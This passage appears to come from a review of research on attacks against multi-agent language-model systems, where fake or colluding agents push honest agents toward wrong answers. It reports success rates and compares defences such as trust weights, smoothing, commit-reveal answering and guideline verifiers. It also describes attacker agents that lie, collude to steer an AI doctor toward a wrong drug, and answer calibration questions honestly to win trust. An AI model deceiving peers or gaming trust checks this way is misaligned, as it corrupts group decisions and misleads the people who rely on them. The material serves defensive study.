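Attackers can't completely take over a group whose honest agents hold on to some of their first opinions. Suppose ten honest agents and one attacker all have equal weight, and each honest agent's final belief is half its own first opinion and half the group's average. By the model's equations, the attacker then determines 9% of the honest agents' final beliefs. If the group's average counts for 80% instead of 50%, the attacker's share rises to 29%. With five fakes and the original 50% weight, the fakes' combined share is 26%.

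Abedini and colleagues tested the model on six language models, using questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. When fitted to the earlier rounds of a discussion, the model explained 77% to 97% of the variation in beliefs in the last three rounds. They then measured how often an attacker turned honest agents away from correct answers, using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate was 65% when all messages passed through the attacker, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24% when the attacker could reach only a central honest agent.

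The model suggests three remedies:

- **More honest agents** dilute the attacker's influence. Growing the groups from four agents to eight generally reduced the damage, but each agent costs money to run, and an attacker at the centre remained dangerous. Huang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from extra honest agents in their discussions.
- **More stubborn honest agents** resist persuasion. They also resist correction, and a stubborn agent that is honest but mistaken can distort the result.
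- **Less trust in the attacker** avoids both problems, but someone has to work out which agents deserve less trust.

For the third remedy, the system's owner gave the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers and scored the answers they gave before hearing from their peers. The owner then attached a trust weight to each agent's messages and told the other agents to rely on the weights. In a second version, the owner also checked a random 20% of the later questions and adjusted the weights. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

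| Model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker answers it honestly | Warm-up and later checks, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

An attacker who recognised the warm-up questions and answered them honestly did far more damage than it did with no defence, because the other agents had instructions to follow trusted peers. Later checks helped a lot, but three of the five models still did worse than they did without trust weights. The checks also require the owner to know the answers to a fifth of the real questions. An attacker who needs only one successful lie has an 80% chance of avoiding a check on that question, and a check afterwards would come too late.

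### Smoothing out small lies

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique that protects image classifiers from small changes to a picture. An agent queries each neighbour several times, adding slightly different random noise to the numbers each time, then drops the most extreme replies and averages the rest. It does the same with its own decision, and takes more samples if the first few vary a lot.

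A test of smoothing used ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents in a ring that had to agree on a number between 0 and 1. Without smoothing, malicious agents shifted the normal agents' final numbers by 0.125 on average. With smoothing, the shift was 0.013. In a simulation of ten drones, smoothing largely preserved a flight formation that broke up without it when some drones reported false positions.

The mathematical guarantee covers only false reports that differ from the true ones by less than a certain distance. That limit makes sense for a drone's position, but not for a yes-or-no answer, which can't be slightly false. Repeated queries can expose a model that invents a different answer each time, but not a fake agent that always answers "safe". Each repeat also requires another model call.

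### Checking instead of counting

All of these methods work better if agents answer before they see each other's answers. To stop attackers from waiting for the honest answers, each agent can first publish a hash of its answer combined with a secret random number, then reveal the answer and the number once all the hashes are in.

Agents that answer blind can still agree on a wrong answer, as in the unanimous medical answers described earlier. Wang and colleagues' search for counter-evidence can help by testing a unanimous answer against outside documents. In control tests on the standard exam questions, the documents mattered more than the challenge. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of wrong answers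 and 3.6% of correct ones.

At those rates, about 12 of the 100 wrong answers and 23 of the 646 correct ones would change. An answer that changes therefore has about a 34% chance of having been wrong, compared with 13.4% for unanimous answers overall, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. If an answer doesn't change, the chance that it is wrong falls only to 12.4%, which is very little reassurance.

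Wang and colleagues therefore use the test to decide when a system should decline to answer. They combine the share of the eight answers that survive with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another, and set a cut-off using questions with known answers. With a target error rate of 15% or less, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. With more calibration questions, it could answer 89% of the unanimous questions within the same target.

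The test took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers. Its guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the calibration questions. An attacker who chooses when to attack can break that condition, and one who can add documents to the search collection can plant false counter-evidence.

When the models took until the fourth round of discussion to agree, their answer was wrong 58.2% of the time, far more often than when they agreed immediately. Harder questions probably explain much of this. Still, late agreement deserves less confidence than immediate agreement, at least in this system, which told its models to converge.

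### A verifier with the guidelines

Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, tested a more direct check. An "AI doctor" answered 50 questions about medication after four colluding assistants had recommended the same wrong treatment. In one case, the assistants persuaded it to prescribe hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure instead of the standard drug lisinopril.

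| AI doctor | Attack succeeded | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed to follow a consensus of more than three | 100% | 0% |
| Told to respect the majority | 98% | 2% |
| Told to reason independently | 98% | 2% |
| Told to respect the majority, with a verifier | 0% | 100% |

The first row follows from the program. The third row is harder to interpret because Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as a successful attack, even a different dose of the right drug. They don't report how often the independent doctor erred without colluding assistants. In a smaller trial with two assistants, the independent doctor failed while the one told to respect the majority did not, which suggests that strict marking explains part of the 98%.

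The verifier compared the doctor's prescription with the guidelines and overruled it if they differed. But as Bashir and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier relied on the same reference answers used for marking, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that a group can neutralise a fake consensus by letting a check against a reliable reference override it, but not how often a verifier would find the right guideline or apply it correctly to a patient with several illnesses.

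### When checking is possible

Checking is most useful when it is easier than finding the answer. A program can test code or verify a formal proof regardless of how many agents vouch for it. An agent could likewise run the software package in an isolated environment. Suppose this test detects 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of safe packages. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the package is unsafe by 18, a larger factor than three independent peers would give, and fake votes can't change the result. A clean result is weaker evidence, because malware can be written to stay inactive during a test.

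Checking a claim against a reference also works, provided the attacker cannot alter the reference. A guideline from a medical authority meets this condition better than a wiki that any agent can edit. The verifier should also fetch the document directly, because a peer's quotation from it is no more trustworthy than the peer's other reports.

Other questions have no answer that the group can look up or test. Nobody can check a forecast before the event, and a buyer's agent may be the only witness to whether a seller delivered. Some choices, such as which of two designs a group prefers, have no correct answer. The group then has to rely on blind answers, one vote per principal and a rule that favours the less harmful mistake. It can also reduce what depends on the vote, for instance by first installing the package on a machine with no passwords or access to the rest of the network.
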